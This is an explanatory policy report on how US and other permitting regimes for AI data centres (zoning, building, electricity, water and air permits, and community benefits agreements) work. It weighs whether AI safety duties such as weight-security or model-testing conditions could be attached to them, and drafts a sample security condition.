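# Attaching AI safety obligations to data-centre siting, zoning, power and water permits

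## Data centres, frontier AI and the permits they need

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Banks, hospitals and websites have relied on data centres for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now build far larger ones. In the United States, each of these needs approvals for land use, construction, electricity and water, and usually for generator exhaust, before it can open. An authority that grants an approval can often attach a permit condition, a duty that the permit holder must meet to get or keep the approval. Most of these duties concern matters like noise and water. In principle they could also concern the safety of the AI, for instance by requiring a company to report dangerous incidents or to insure against harm its models might cause. How well that would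 work depends a good deal on what the permits are for and who grants them.

### What sets an AI data centre apart

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as any cluster of buildings that shares a hardware owner or operator and runs chips specialised for AI. Developers use these sites to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers.

AI data centres differ most plainly from ordinary ones in their electricity use. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most data centres built in the past were one or two megawatts or smaller, whereas new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The power also goes into a much smaller space. A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, commonly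 uses about 10 kilowatts in an ordinary facility. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard AI rack from the chipmaker Nvidia uses over 100 kilowatts. It holds 72 processors and is a little over two metres tall. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so the operator runs liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and releases the heat outdoors, in some designs by evaporating a great deal of water.

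Epoch AI (2025) estimated that AI data centres typically cost $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would cost about $8.7 billion and a two-megawatt facility less than $60 million. A two-megawatt facility with ordinary servers would cost even less, because they are cheaper than AI chips.

Developers build on this scale because of how they train models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, over an enormous number of small steps. The processors have to exchange results throughout, which is faster when they are packed close together. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) grows about fivefold a year. A single 2024 iPad would have needed several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Running a finished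 model for millions of users takes the same kind of hardware.

A 300-megawatt site is huge by ordinary standards but mid-sized for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a site at peak draws 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computing hardware needs, so this one would have 214 to 250 megawatts for computing. At 100 kilowatts a rack, that is enough for at most 2,500 racks, or 180,000 processors. Training Grok 4 took about 100,000 processors of an older and slower type, and Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later would take the equivalent of 2.5 million. The site could therefore train a model of Grok 4's class, but it could supply only part of the computing for a record-setting run. The largest site operating in November 2026, which Amazon built for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had an estimated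 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Six approvals for one project

Suppose a company wants to build a site with 300 megawatts of total power on open land at the edge of a US city. The company that will run the building and its equipment is the data-centre operator. It may itself be a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable level, or it may be a cloud provider or a landlord. No single agency will decide on the project. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) shows responsibilities divided among local governments, state agencies and utilities. Many reviews run at the same time, so the usual order described below can vary. The federal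 government adds its own environmental review if the project uses federal land or money or needs a permit to fill wetlands, as Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* explains.

A data-centre project must first satisfy local zoning rules. A city or county divides its land into zones and lists the uses it allows in each. If data centres are on the list for the chosen plot, the project may qualify for by-right approval, which means staff check the plans against the written rules and must approve them if they comply. For years, Aurora, Illinois, had no category for data centres in its code, so it classed them as warehouses and approved them by right, without a public hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). By-right approval gives a local government no opportunity to attach conditions to a particular project, as the AI Now Institute,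 a research group critical of the industry, stresses in *Local Interventions*.

Where the code requires a conditional use permit (also called a special use permit or special exception), a board or council holds a hearing on the individual project and may approve it with conditions. If the land needs rezoning, elected officials have even more discretion, because they are changing the rules rather than applying them. Cities have been moving towards case-by-case decisions. In November 2026, the Minneapolis council voted narrowly to require its own approval for every new data centre (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations*, 2026).

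Local governments cannot always block data centres or set conditions on them. Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, refused to let a project called Tango expand, but county staff later approved nearly 700,000 square feet of data-centre space on the same property, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County said no to Project Tango expansion*. County leaders in Texas have few ways to regulate or stop a project, according to GovTech's *North Texas Counties Continue Weighing Data Center Proposals* (2026). A developer who dislikes conditions can look for land where local control is similarly limited.

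Next, local building and fire officials check the drawings against construction and fire codes before issuing a building permit. For a data centre, they look closely at fuel storage, batteries, backup generators, fire suppression and access for fire engines. They exercise technical judgement, but a design that meets the code gets its permit, so this stage is faster than rezoning. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) lists one or two months for the building permit and 12 to 24 months for rezoning. A city that wants more say over fire risk can address it at the zoning stage. Phoenix has done so with a special permit that covers fire risk, emergency access, noise and grid reliability, according to North Central News.

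The operator applies to the electric utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, then offers a contract, and a state utility commission oversees the terms. In Utah, a project that expects to reach 100 megawatts within five years may buy from the existing utility or from a separate large-scale generator, and the commission reviews some of these contracts in a public docket. The utility has discretion over engineering and timing, and the commission over whether the arrangement treats other customers fairly, but neither decides whether the town wants a data centre.

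A data centre usually gets water through an agreement with the city's water utility. According to the Utah Legislature's overview, most projects that use an existing supply need no direct review by the state's water-rights agency, but a project that develops its own water rights does need one, and others have 20 days to protest. A local decision alone can deny a project city water. Tucson's council did this to the developer of Project Blue by refusing to bring the project's land inside the city limits, as AZ Luminaria recounted in *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026).

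The air permit covers the generators. A state agency decides whether to grant it, or a local air district in places such as California. Almost every data centre keeps diesel engines for power cuts. According to the emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, uncontrolled diesel engines emit about 4.2 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per gigajoule of electricity, so a fleet that carried the full 300 megawatts would emit roughly five tons an hour. Utah requires an approval order at five tons a year, which the fleet would reach in about an hour. In areas that fail federal air standards, stricter federal review starts at 100 tons a year, which the fleet would reach in about twenty hours. Modern exhaust controls would lengthen both times considerably. The agency can therefore limit running hours and demand cleaner equipment after a public comment period, but it acts under pollution law, to protect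 air quality. When xAI installed 35 portable gas turbines at its Memphis site, the eventual permit allowed 15 until 2027 and capped their total pollution below 100 tons a year, according to Legal Planet.

The certificate of occupancy comes last. The building official issues it after final inspections, and nobody may use the building without it. The official has little freedom to refuse a certificate to a building that passes, but a city may be able to revoke one later. In 2026 St. Louis approved a conditional use permit for a data centre in a former warehouse and reserved the power to revoke the occupancy permit if the developer breaks a condition and does not correct the fault. An operator that could be left with billions of dollars of idle chips would fear revocation more than most fines. AI Now recommends this remedy but cautions that cities may need to check whether their law permits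 it.

In England the developer would apply to the local planning authority for planning permission, which can carry conditions, or could ask ministers to direct the project into the national regime for major infrastructure. Network companies regulated by Ofgem provide the grid connection, the regional water company supplies water, the Environment Agency issues permits for large banks of generators, and a building-control body signs off the finished work. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own planning systems. In the European Union, which has no single data-centre permit, national and local authorities decide on land and buildings, and national regulators supervise the grid. They work within EU rules such as the Industrial Emissions Directive, which requires a permit for combustion plant with a total thermal input of 50 megawatts or more.

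### Site, security and model conditions

Three kinds of condition could attach to approvals like these, and they reach progressively further into the business.

A site condition concerns the facility's physical effects, such as noise, fire, water use or load on the grid. Under a duty to report fires, for example, an operator whose backup batteries ignite must tell the authority within a set time what burned and why.

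A security condition concerns protecting the equipment, data and model weights at the facility. One example is a duty to report the theft of model weights. Weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it and without any safeguards the developer runs alongside it.

A model condition concerns the AI models that a developer trains or runs at the site. It might require the developer to test each new model before putting it to use, checking for dangerous abilities such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided.

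A data-centre operator can report a fire from its own alarms, but whether it would notice the theft of a model's files depends on who guards them. An operator that leases space to a tenant cannot test the tenant's model, because the tenant has it.

### Local permits and distant harms

Permits are hard to use for AI safety because they govern local physical effects, while the harms that people fear from frontier AI may occur anywhere. A zoning board considers a building's effects on its neighbours, and an air agency considers its emissions. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen may have been trained in a data centre in Ohio, run on servers in Oregon and used on another continent. Distance hardly affects the service. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about four times that, while a thousand-word reply takes some ten seconds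 to generate.

The link between the site and the harm varies across the three examples. A fire starts at the site and endangers people nearby, so a duty to report it is the kind of condition permits normally include. Model weights may also be stolen at the site, but most of the people endangered by the theft live elsewhere. The link is weakest for dangerous capabilities. The developer can test for them in another building, the harm can occur in another country, and if the town refuses the permit, the developer can train the same model somewhere else.

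Local officials may not know whose models a data centre will run. AI Now notes that some developers apply before they have tenants, and in Virginia 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed nondisclosure agreements. A site can also serve many customers at once, and its customers can change long after the hearing.

The owner of an AI model can copy or move it in secret, but a frontier data centre costs billions, cannot be moved, has cooling equipment that is visible to satellites, and needs permission from several public bodies. The case for attaching safety obligations to these permits is that governments have few other points at which they can so easily find a frontier developer's work and delay it. It is less certain whether the law lets an authority use permit conditions to address distant harms, since courts consider how closely a condition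 relates to the project and higher levels of government can override local rules.

Actual permit conditions have mostly dealt with a data centre's local physical effects. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) set nine areas of compliance. The highlights that the city announced are demanding, and include closed-loop cooling, half the energy from renewable sources within five years, acoustic enclosures, and generator tests only during fixed weekday hours. None of them concerns the security of the computers or the behaviour of the models. Two terms in a separate community benefits agreement (a contract in which a developer promises benefits or safeguards to the host community) do concern who uses the computers and for what, though the city has not applied them to AI. The developer must disclose its tenants publicly unless national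 security prevents it, and must not lease to tenants who mainly mine cryptocurrency or pursue "other undesirable business uses".

The wider record looks much the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviewed 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026, and found the same three worries behind them: noise, water and household electricity bills. Fourteen were moratoria, temporary stops on accepting or approving applications. *Data Centers, Water, and Energy* (2026), a toolkit for Minnesota officials by Harrington, Coleman and colleagues, lists topics for local codes, from noise and site design to decommissioning. Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*, which lawyers wrote for developers, includes the ISO 27000 information-security standards among operating requirements but names no permit that imposes them. Even AI Now, which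 wants towns to use every power they have against data centres, leaves harmful uses of AI to separate laws on the technology.

No known local permit regulates the AI models that a developer trains or runs at a site. The closest precedent is Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, which set lease terms for AI data centres on federal land.

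## Conditions on zoning and planning permission

Zoning gives local officials more freedom to write their own terms than most other stages of a data-centre project, provided the code requires them to decide each project individually. Under by-right approval, planners only check a project against the code, so a planner who thinks the operator should keep guards at the door cannot require them unless the code does. The town could write such a rule into its code for every data centre, but it would normally have to do so before the developer applied, and the same rule would have to suit both a bank's server room and a frontier developer's campus.

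### From code amendment to appeal

A town that wants to set conditions project by project starts by amending its zoning code. In *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, the AI Now Institute advises towns to define data centres as a separate class and require a conditional use permit for both new sites and expansions. A single sentence in Mount Joy Township's *Data Centers and Battery Energy Storage Systems*, a Pennsylvania zoning amendment, allows data centres only by conditional use.

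It is hard to define which facilities a zoning condition should cover. AI Now suggests a very broad definition, covering any facility that houses computers to store, manage, process or transmit digital information. The alternative is to regulate "large-load customers" of every kind, which may help where a state has barred rules aimed at data centres, but also gives factories a reason to join the opposition. Neither definition singles out frontier AI, since the first also covers a bank's servers and the second an aluminium smelter. Ransom Township's *Data Center Land Use Ordinance* (2026), a draft from Pennsylvania, names "artificial intelligence computing facilities" but lists them alongside cryptocurrency mines and server farms. A town that wanted to impose a condition on AI models would need a further definition based on what the computers do.

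Once the code is in place, the developer applies with a site plan and usually with studies of noise, traffic and water. Planning staff collect comments from the fire, water and engineering departments, then write a report that assesses the project against the code's criteria, recommends a decision and often includes a first draft of the conditions. Few planning departments employ anyone who could assess computer security, let alone an AI model, so someone outside the department would probably have to write a condition on either subject.

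The board or council then holds a public hearing, which often resembles a small trial, with sworn witnesses, cross-examination and a transcript. Afterwards the members make written findings on whether the project meets each criterion. They may have little freedom to refuse. In Springdale, Pennsylvania, the council voted five to two to approve a 180-megawatt data centre after more than a dozen speakers had raised concerns. The borough's manager said that once an applicant shows compliance with the zoning ordinance, "approval of the application is mandatory and not discretionary", PublicSource reported. The council attached 19 conditions, including noise controls, landscaping and screening.

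Conditions matter most in places like Springdale, where officials cannot refuse a project outright. Pennsylvania codes typically let the board add safeguards that serve the purposes of the zoning ordinance, and treat a breach as a violation of the ordinance. A town that wants to impose security conditions would be wise to name security among those purposes before anyone applies. Courts decide how closely a condition must relate to the project.

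In Pennsylvania, either side can appeal to the county court within 30 days, and an applicant who misses that deadline is generally bound by the conditions. The board must open the hearing within 60 days of the application and issue a written decision within 45 days of the last session. If it misses either deadline and the applicant has not agreed to an extension, the law treats the application as approved, without any conditions from the board. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move forward* (2026) reports that a county judge has allowed two landowners to continue their challenge to one such approval, for a 100-acre project.

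### Plymouth Township's 43 conditions

Plymouth Township, in the suburbs of Philadelphia, asked for more than twice as many conditions as Springdale. The developer Brian O'Neill wants to turn ten buildings of a closed steel mill into a two-million-square-foot data centre powered by its own gas turbines. WHYY's *Plymouth Township pushes back against proposed Conshohocken data center* (2026) reports that the township's planning agency unanimously declined to recommend the plan in 2025. O'Neill withdrew the plan over a legal technicality and applied again in May 2026.

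The township responded with a nine-page list of 43 demands. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pennsylvania town lists 43 specific demands to approve new AI data center*, they cover noise, light, air pollution, water and power use, land use, taxes and the eventual decommissioning of the site. All of these except taxes could be handled by site conditions. None of the reported subjects would call for a security condition or a model condition.

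A model condition would have been difficult to negotiate anyway, because O'Neill had not named an operator or a tenant, so the township had no company to ask about how it tests its models. He told one newspaper that the tenants would be in the life sciences, and later told WHYY that he was talking to a "top 5 technology company". Either could matter to AI safety, since a life-sciences tenant might run models that are unusually good at biology.

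An appointed zoning hearing board will decide O'Neill's application, though the council opposes it and can argue for its 43 conditions. O'Neill applied for a special exception because the township's code allowed warehouses and laboratories in its heavy industrial zone but did not mention data centres. In Pennsylvania, zoning hearing boards decide special exceptions, while the elected council or board of supervisors decides conditional uses. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the council's power when it reported that the township would approve the project if O'Neill met those conditions.

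The township could have given its council that decision by passing an ordinance that made data centres a conditional use. The state and the county had both recommended such ordinances, according to MoreThanTheCurve's *Plymouth Township's council released a statement on data center application* (2026). The local news site asked the council in June whether it had begun drafting one, and had received no answer by the time of publication.

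State law explains why the township drew up a list rather than opposing the project outright. In most states a town may exclude a business it finds disagreeable, but a Pennsylvania town must set aside some land for every lawful use, as Spotlight PA (2026) explained. If its zoning leaves a use out, a developer can bring a substantive validity challenge, arguing that the ordinance is unlawfully exclusionary. O'Neill filed one in July. The Inquirer's *Rowdy residents at Plymouth Township zoning meeting draw rebukes* (2026) reports his warning that the township would have to negotiate in good faith or he would win approval "by right". A board may still reject an application that fails the ordinance's criteria, but a blanket refusal is risky because a township that loses the challenge may end up with the data centre and few of the conditions it wanted.

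The council said that O'Neill had rejected its safeguards and was demanding "approval by tantrum". He called the council's accusations a lie and said he had agreed to "the majority" of the conditions, according to The Inquirer's *In Montco data center fight, local officials say a developer has 'bullied' them* (2026).

The board began taking evidence on 6 August, and the hearing shows how zoning procedure favours objections about local harms. The board spent much of the session deciding who could take part. It admitted Frances Wood, who has asthma and lives about 400 feet from the mill, after she described her fears about its emissions. Someone in another state who feared what a model trained there might do would have had much more trouble showing a personal stake.

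O'Neill's expert witness, the engineer Richard Roseberry, came closer to the subject of AI than any of the reported conditions did. He argued that a data centre belongs in an industrial zone because it resembles a factory, testifying that data is a raw material for manufacturing and "AI is a product", according to WHYY's *Plymouth Township, Conshohocken-area residents shout, boo, as hearing for data center begins*. Zoning boards do not usually ask whether a factory's products are safe, so the analogy gives the board little reason to ask that about AI. When the site was a steel mill, zoning covered its smoke and noise but not the strength of a bridge made from its steel.

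Wilson (2026) reported in *Plymouth Township data center plan draws neighbor concerns over noise, emissions* that hearings continued into October. The application was still pending on 4 November. In August, the supervisors of neighbouring Upper Merion unanimously rejected O'Neill's plan for a 4.6-million-square-foot campus, and he sued in September to force approval. He withdrew a related zoning appeal in October, but his lawyer told DuChene that the lawsuits would go ahead (*Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?*, 2026).

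### Contracts between developers and communities

Towns can also obtain promises by contract. In a development agreement, a local government typically promises a developer stable zoning rules, roads or tax relief, and the developer promises money, infrastructure or limits on the project. A community benefits agreement is similar but focuses on what the community gains, and a residents' group can sign one in place of the government. Similarly, a planning authority in England can attach conditions to planning permission, and the developer can also enter into a planning obligation, which binds later owners of the land, under section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990.

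A contract may bind a developer to duties that the authority has no legal power to impose as permit conditions, because the developer has agreed to them. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, states that the developer's commitments do not arise from any local ordinance or regulation.

In Frederick County, Maryland, a data-centre developer agreed to more than the zoning required. The industrial zoning would have allowed noise of up to 70 decibels at the property line, but the developer accepted a limit of 55. It also agreed to support future state legislation that would tax equipment like its own, which no zoning board could have ordered it to do. A frontier AI developer could likewise promise a town that it will test its models or protect their weights, even if the town had no power to require it.

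The developer needs a reason to sign, and the town has little to offer where the law already entitles the developer to approval, as in Springdale. Tax relief often gives a town more leverage. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, agreed to tax rebates worth an estimated $529 million, in a deal that also brings it $18 million for a community fund. A city giving up that much revenue could reasonably ask for some security commitments too.

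Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) warns that a city signing a community benefits agreement must avoid terms that could support a regulatory takings claim, meaning a claim that the government has in effect taken private property without paying for it. It notes that another local group might sign where the government cannot. Local governments can also secure commitments by settling a lawsuit. Saline Township, Michigan, negotiated limits on water use and noise, along with millions of dollars in contributions, to settle a lawsuit over a data centre, according to The Sun Times News.

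A contract can also block later regulation. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances passed after the project's approval do not apply to the developers unless the developers accept them. Under Frederick County's agreement, the county is in breach if it adopts any new rule that restricts the use of the site. These terms could prevent either place from later regulating AI security at its data centre. A town that wants to keep that option should write an exception for future safety rules into the agreement.

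### What the signed agreements contain

Agreements of this kind are hard to find, partly because developers and officials often negotiate under nondisclosure agreements. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes searching news reports and filing public records requests. The Federation's full report of September 2026 compares ten agreements, although the St. Louis terms were not yet final.

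Most of the promises concern money. Nine agreements deal with taxes, eight with financial contributions and eight with public improvements such as roads. Six cover energy, six cover water and five cover noise, often in vague terms. The table below gives a selection.

| Agreement | Some of the developer's promises | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for a foundation and a clean-energy fund; no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day | Notice and time to correct the breach, with recourse to a court in some cases; a letter of credit secures the money |
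| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million for a community fund; at least 15 employees per phase | After 60 days to correct it, the city may suspend or end the agreement or take legal action |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years; $5 million for a fire station; a 60-decibel noise limit | 30 days to correct it, then a meeting, non-binding mediation and finally a lawsuit |
| El Paso, Texas | $800 million of investment and 50 jobs | The city ends the agreement or reduces the tax relief |
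| Pima County, Arizona | Air cooling; renewable energy credits to match consumption | No court order to perform; disputes over renewable energy go to non-binding mediation |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects; a 55-decibel noise limit | After 60 days to correct it and non-binding arbitration, the county may seek damages |

The Federation sorted the terms under 15 headings, none of which concerns AI models or the security of the computers. The contracts could still contain such a clause, but the Federation would probably have noticed a duty to test models in such a detailed comparison. El Paso's agreement has a general conduct clause requiring "legitimate and ethical business practices" under the city's rules and anti-corruption law, which would be hard to read as a duty of AI safety.

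These remedies would need changes before they could support an AI safety promise. Damages for a broken contract ordinarily compensate the other party for its own loss. If thieves copied a model's weights from a data centre in Festus, the city might lose almost nothing, even if the theft caused great harm elsewhere. An agreement could instead fix the sum owed in advance, as St. Louis proposes for cases where the developer hires fewer people than it promised. It could also let the town ask a court to order the company to keep its promises. DeKalb's agreement allows such orders, but Pima County's rules them out.

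Local governments also differ in how they handle changes of ownership. Frederick County requires its written approval for a transfer and binds later owners. Marysville, Ohio, lets the developer pass its obligations to an affiliate or a purchaser without the city's approval, and releases the developer from liability once it gives notice. Cedar Rapids normally requires the city's consent to a transfer but exempts leases, which is a serious gap for AI safety because a frontier developer may well be a tenant.

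Local officials told the Federation that agreements should supplement ordinances rather than replace them. AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* is more critical of agreements, on the grounds that each covers only one project and that a few residents may make concessions without the rest of the community's support. Both objections apply to AI safety, the second especially, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm live outside the town and have no part in the negotiation.

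### What the toolkits and model ordinances ask for

Towns often borrow their ordinances from published guides, so a guide that included AI safety conditions could spread them quickly, but the main guides have focused on other matters. AI Now's list of permit conditions includes approved plans for water, energy and noise, ongoing disclosure, job standards, and a report on displacement and environmental effects. It does not require developers to secure model weights or test models.

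AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) has a section called "Protect Constituents from AI Harms" in each of its local, state and federal recommendations, but it treats the subject separately from its chapter on conditional use permits. This is some evidence that even determined opponents of data centres do not see a permit as the natural place to regulate models.

The Model Climate Laws Initiative's *MCLI Model Local Law for Data Centers*, written at the request of mayors, allows data centres only in designated districts and by special permit, requires all their electricity to come from renewable energy, storage or distributed resources, and prohibits nondisclosure agreements. It also requires the developer to sign a community benefits agreement that meets minimum standards. Requiring a signature gives the town more leverage but creates a legal risk, because a developer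 that must sign to get a permit can argue that the promises are in effect permit conditions and should face the same legal tests.

Planners in Pennsylvania are more cautious. Montgomery County, which contains Plymouth Township, published the *2026 Data Center Ordinance Guide* (2026) with Chester County. The guide strongly recommends conditional use, but adds that state or federal governments can regulate some data-centre issues better. Perkasie Borough (2026), which was preparing its own ordinance, summarised the guide's subjects as buffers, noise, lighting, traffic, energy, water and emergency services. The model ordinance from the Tri-County Regional Planning Commission (2026) offers municipalities optional provisions and warns that some topics may not belong in a zoning ordinance.

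Coordination with emergency services is the most promising basis for a security condition. Delaware County's guidance on data centres (2026), also from Pennsylvania, tells operators to stay in regular contact with local fire companies so that crews know what to expect on a call. A town could extend this arrangement to its police, who would have to respond to a break-in.

### A sample security condition

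The illustrative condition below builds on that opening. No authority has adopted it, and a town would need legal advice before using it.

> (1) This condition covers every room where the permit holder or a tenant stores or runs the weights of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before a tenant moves in, the permit holder must obtain the tenant's signed statement of whether it will store or run such weights. (2) Nobody may store or run such weights in a room until an independent assessor certifies to the zoning officer that the permit holder controls entry to the room, checks the background of everyone who enters unescorted, and destroys discarded storage drives on site. The assessor must repeat the inspection every year. (3) The permit holder must keep its security plan at the facility, where the zoning officer may read but not copy it. (4) The permit holder must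 keep a security contact on duty at all hours and hold a yearly exercise with the local police and fire services. (5) The permit holder must notify the police within 24 hours of discovering a break-in to a covered room or the loss of storage equipment from it. Every lease of a covered room must require the tenant to notify the police within 24 hours of discovering that anyone has copied the weights without permission. (6) This condition does not regulate how anyone designs, trains or uses a model. Compliance with a state or federal law that requires equal or stronger protection satisfies this condition.

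Clause 1 limits the duty to models trained with the most computing power, so it does not cover a bank's servers. California uses the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The signed statement is necessary because a landlord cannot tell what a tenant's processors are running. It also solves Plymouth's problem, because the town can grant the permit before anyone knows who the tenant will be, and the duty will begin when a frontier developer moves in.

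Clause 2 leaves the technical judgement to an assessor, because a zoning officer is unlikely to have the training. It names three specific precautions instead of asking for "adequate security", which would lead to arguments over every inspection. These precautions are modest, and a town could add an information-security standard such as ISO 27001. However, certification mainly shows that a company manages its risks systematically, not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

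Clause 3 keeps the security plan in the building because documents in a town's files may be open to public records requests, and the plan would be useful to burglars. Existing agreements address similar concerns differently. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential, and El Paso lets developers mark material as confidential when somebody requests it. The drawback of Clause 3 is that residents cannot check the plan themselves and have to rely on the assessor and the zoning officer.

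Clause 4 is the easiest to defend as a local matter, because the town's own police and firefighters would enter the building in an emergency and need to know how to do it safely. Delaware County's advice on fire crews has a similar purpose.

Clause 5 divides the duty to report according to what each company can detect. The data-centre operator would notice a broken door or a missing drive. Copying the weights over the internet would leave no physical trace, and only the tenant would be likely to detect it, so the permit holder has to use the lease to require the tenant to report it. Local police could secure the building after a break-in, but they would probably refer a network theft to federal investigators.

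The opening sentence of clause 6 disclaims any control over the model itself, which keeps this a security condition. The rest of the clause is meant to reduce the risk of conflict with higher law and to save the operator from preparing for two inspections on the same subject.

A developer's lawyer would probably attack the tenant's duty in clause 5 first, since a theft over the internet has little to do with land use. A town could move that duty into a development agreement and leave the physical precautions in the permit. Even then, the condition would protect only the copy of the weights held in that town. Frontier AI developers serve their models from many sites, and a thief could target one without such a condition.

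## Conditions on electricity, water and air permits

A zoning board may consider the welfare of the whole town, so it can arguably require guards and background checks at a data centre. The officials who approve the centre's electricity, water and emissions usually have less discretion, because each works under a statute with a narrower purpose and a court can strike down a condition that serves a different one.

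The US Supreme Court drew this line in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The commission then regulated interstate electricity and gas companies, and the civil rights organisation wanted it to forbid them to discriminate in hiring. The commission's statutes referred to the public interest, but the Court held that these words did not give it "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The Court interpreted them in light of the statutes' purpose, which was mainly to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission therefore could not ban discrimination outright, though it could stop companies from passing the costs of discrimination, such as back pay, on to their customers. By the same reasoning, a utility regulator could not order safety tests merely because AI is dangerous, but it might act if a developer's carelessness threatened to raise other people's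 bills. State courts interpret their own statutes and may read them more broadly.

### The duty to serve

An electric utility usually has a monopoly in its territory and, in return, a duty to serve anyone there who pays the published rates and meets reasonable technical requirements. It must also avoid undue discrimination. A utility may charge a steel mill less per unit than a household because supplying the mill costs less, but it may not favour one of two similar customers because it prefers that customer's line of business. Courts in many states also forbid a utility from withholding service over an unrelated matter, such as a debt for something other than electricity. A utility that refused to connect a frontier developer until the developer had tested its models would risk breaking all of these rules.

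A utility can still single out a type of computing that makes supply costlier or riskier. In 2018 the public utility district in Grant County, Washington, which sells cheap hydroelectric power, put cryptocurrency miners into a new "evolving industry" class and raised their rates. It reasoned that the industry was volatile and might collapse, leaving the district with equipment nobody was paying for. Miners sued, and the federal courts ruled for the district. Governments can go further than utilities. For 18 months from December 2022, British Columbia relieved its public utility, BC Hydro, of the duty to connect new cryptocurrency mines. A mining company complained of undue discrimination, but the province's Supreme Court upheld the government's order in 2024.

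Both places acted because of what mining does to the power supply. Neither had to decide whether cryptocurrency is good for the world.

### How a large-load tariff wins approval

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very large electricity users. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a report that these tariffs are becoming more common as states take a more active role.

An investor-owned utility files its proposed terms with the state utility commission, along with evidence of what it costs to serve these customers. The commission then opens a public case, which consumer advocates, large customers and environmental groups can ask to join. Those admitted can demand documents, submit expert testimony and cross-examine the utility's witnesses. The parties often negotiate a settlement, which the commission may accept, change or reject. The commission then issues a written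 order. A losing party can appeal to a court, which considers whether the evidence supports the order and whether the commission stayed within its statutory powers. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives usually set their own terms, so a town that owns its utility has more freedom than one that buys from a private company.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, stopped accepting new data-centre requests in central Ohio in March 2023 because it could not tell which were real. It proposed a data-centre tariff in May 2024. That autumn, technology companies backed one settlement, while the utility, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio and the state's consumer advocate backed a rival one. The technology companies objected that the utility's version applied only to data centres, even though a factory of the same size would put the same load on the grid. The commission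 sided with the utility in July 2025.

Under the tariff, a new data centre above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the electricity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up. A company that signed up for 300 megawatts and used only 150 would be billed for 255. It must also prove it is financially sound or post collateral, and pay an exit fee if it cancels. These terms cut AEP Ohio's queue of data-centre requests from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000.

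Site conditions fit easily into such a tariff, since its purpose is to recover the cost of wires and substations. Security and model conditions do not, but the tariff could address AI safety through credit risk. A frontier developer might stop paying because a disaster had exposed it to ruinous lawsuits, or because a government had ordered it to stop training. A commission could reasonably let the utility ask about those risks when it sets the collateral. As with back pay in the NAACP case, the commission would be protecting other customers from a cost.

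The minimum payments fall due even when the processors are idle, so a later pause in a developer's work would cost the developer more. That added cost might make the developer more careful to avoid a breach, but it would also give it a stronger reason to fight the pause in court. The utility would have little reason to want the site closed.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has more freedom than most states to write rules for large electricity users because most of the state is on a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose wholesale sales are outside federal control. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers customers that ask for 75 megawatts or more and lets the state's utility commission set a lower threshold.

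The law deals first with speculative requests. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets the best offer, so planners receive requests for projects that will never be built. Each applicant must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. It must also tell the utility about its backup generators.

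Other provisions deal with power shortages. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can require large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their demand. A separate voluntary programme pays large users to cut back at a day's notice.

The disclosure rules are the more promising model for AI safety. Texas requires companies to reveal commercially sensitive plans because grid planners need them, and planners have good reasons to ask about AI training too. Thousands of processors work in step during a training run, so their power demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds as they alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Pausing training for an hour also harms customers less than pausing a chatbot service. A utility could ask how much of a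 site's capacity will go to training and who will use it. The state would learn from the answers where frontier training was happening, although a safety agency would need legal authority to see them, since utilities generally keep such information confidential.

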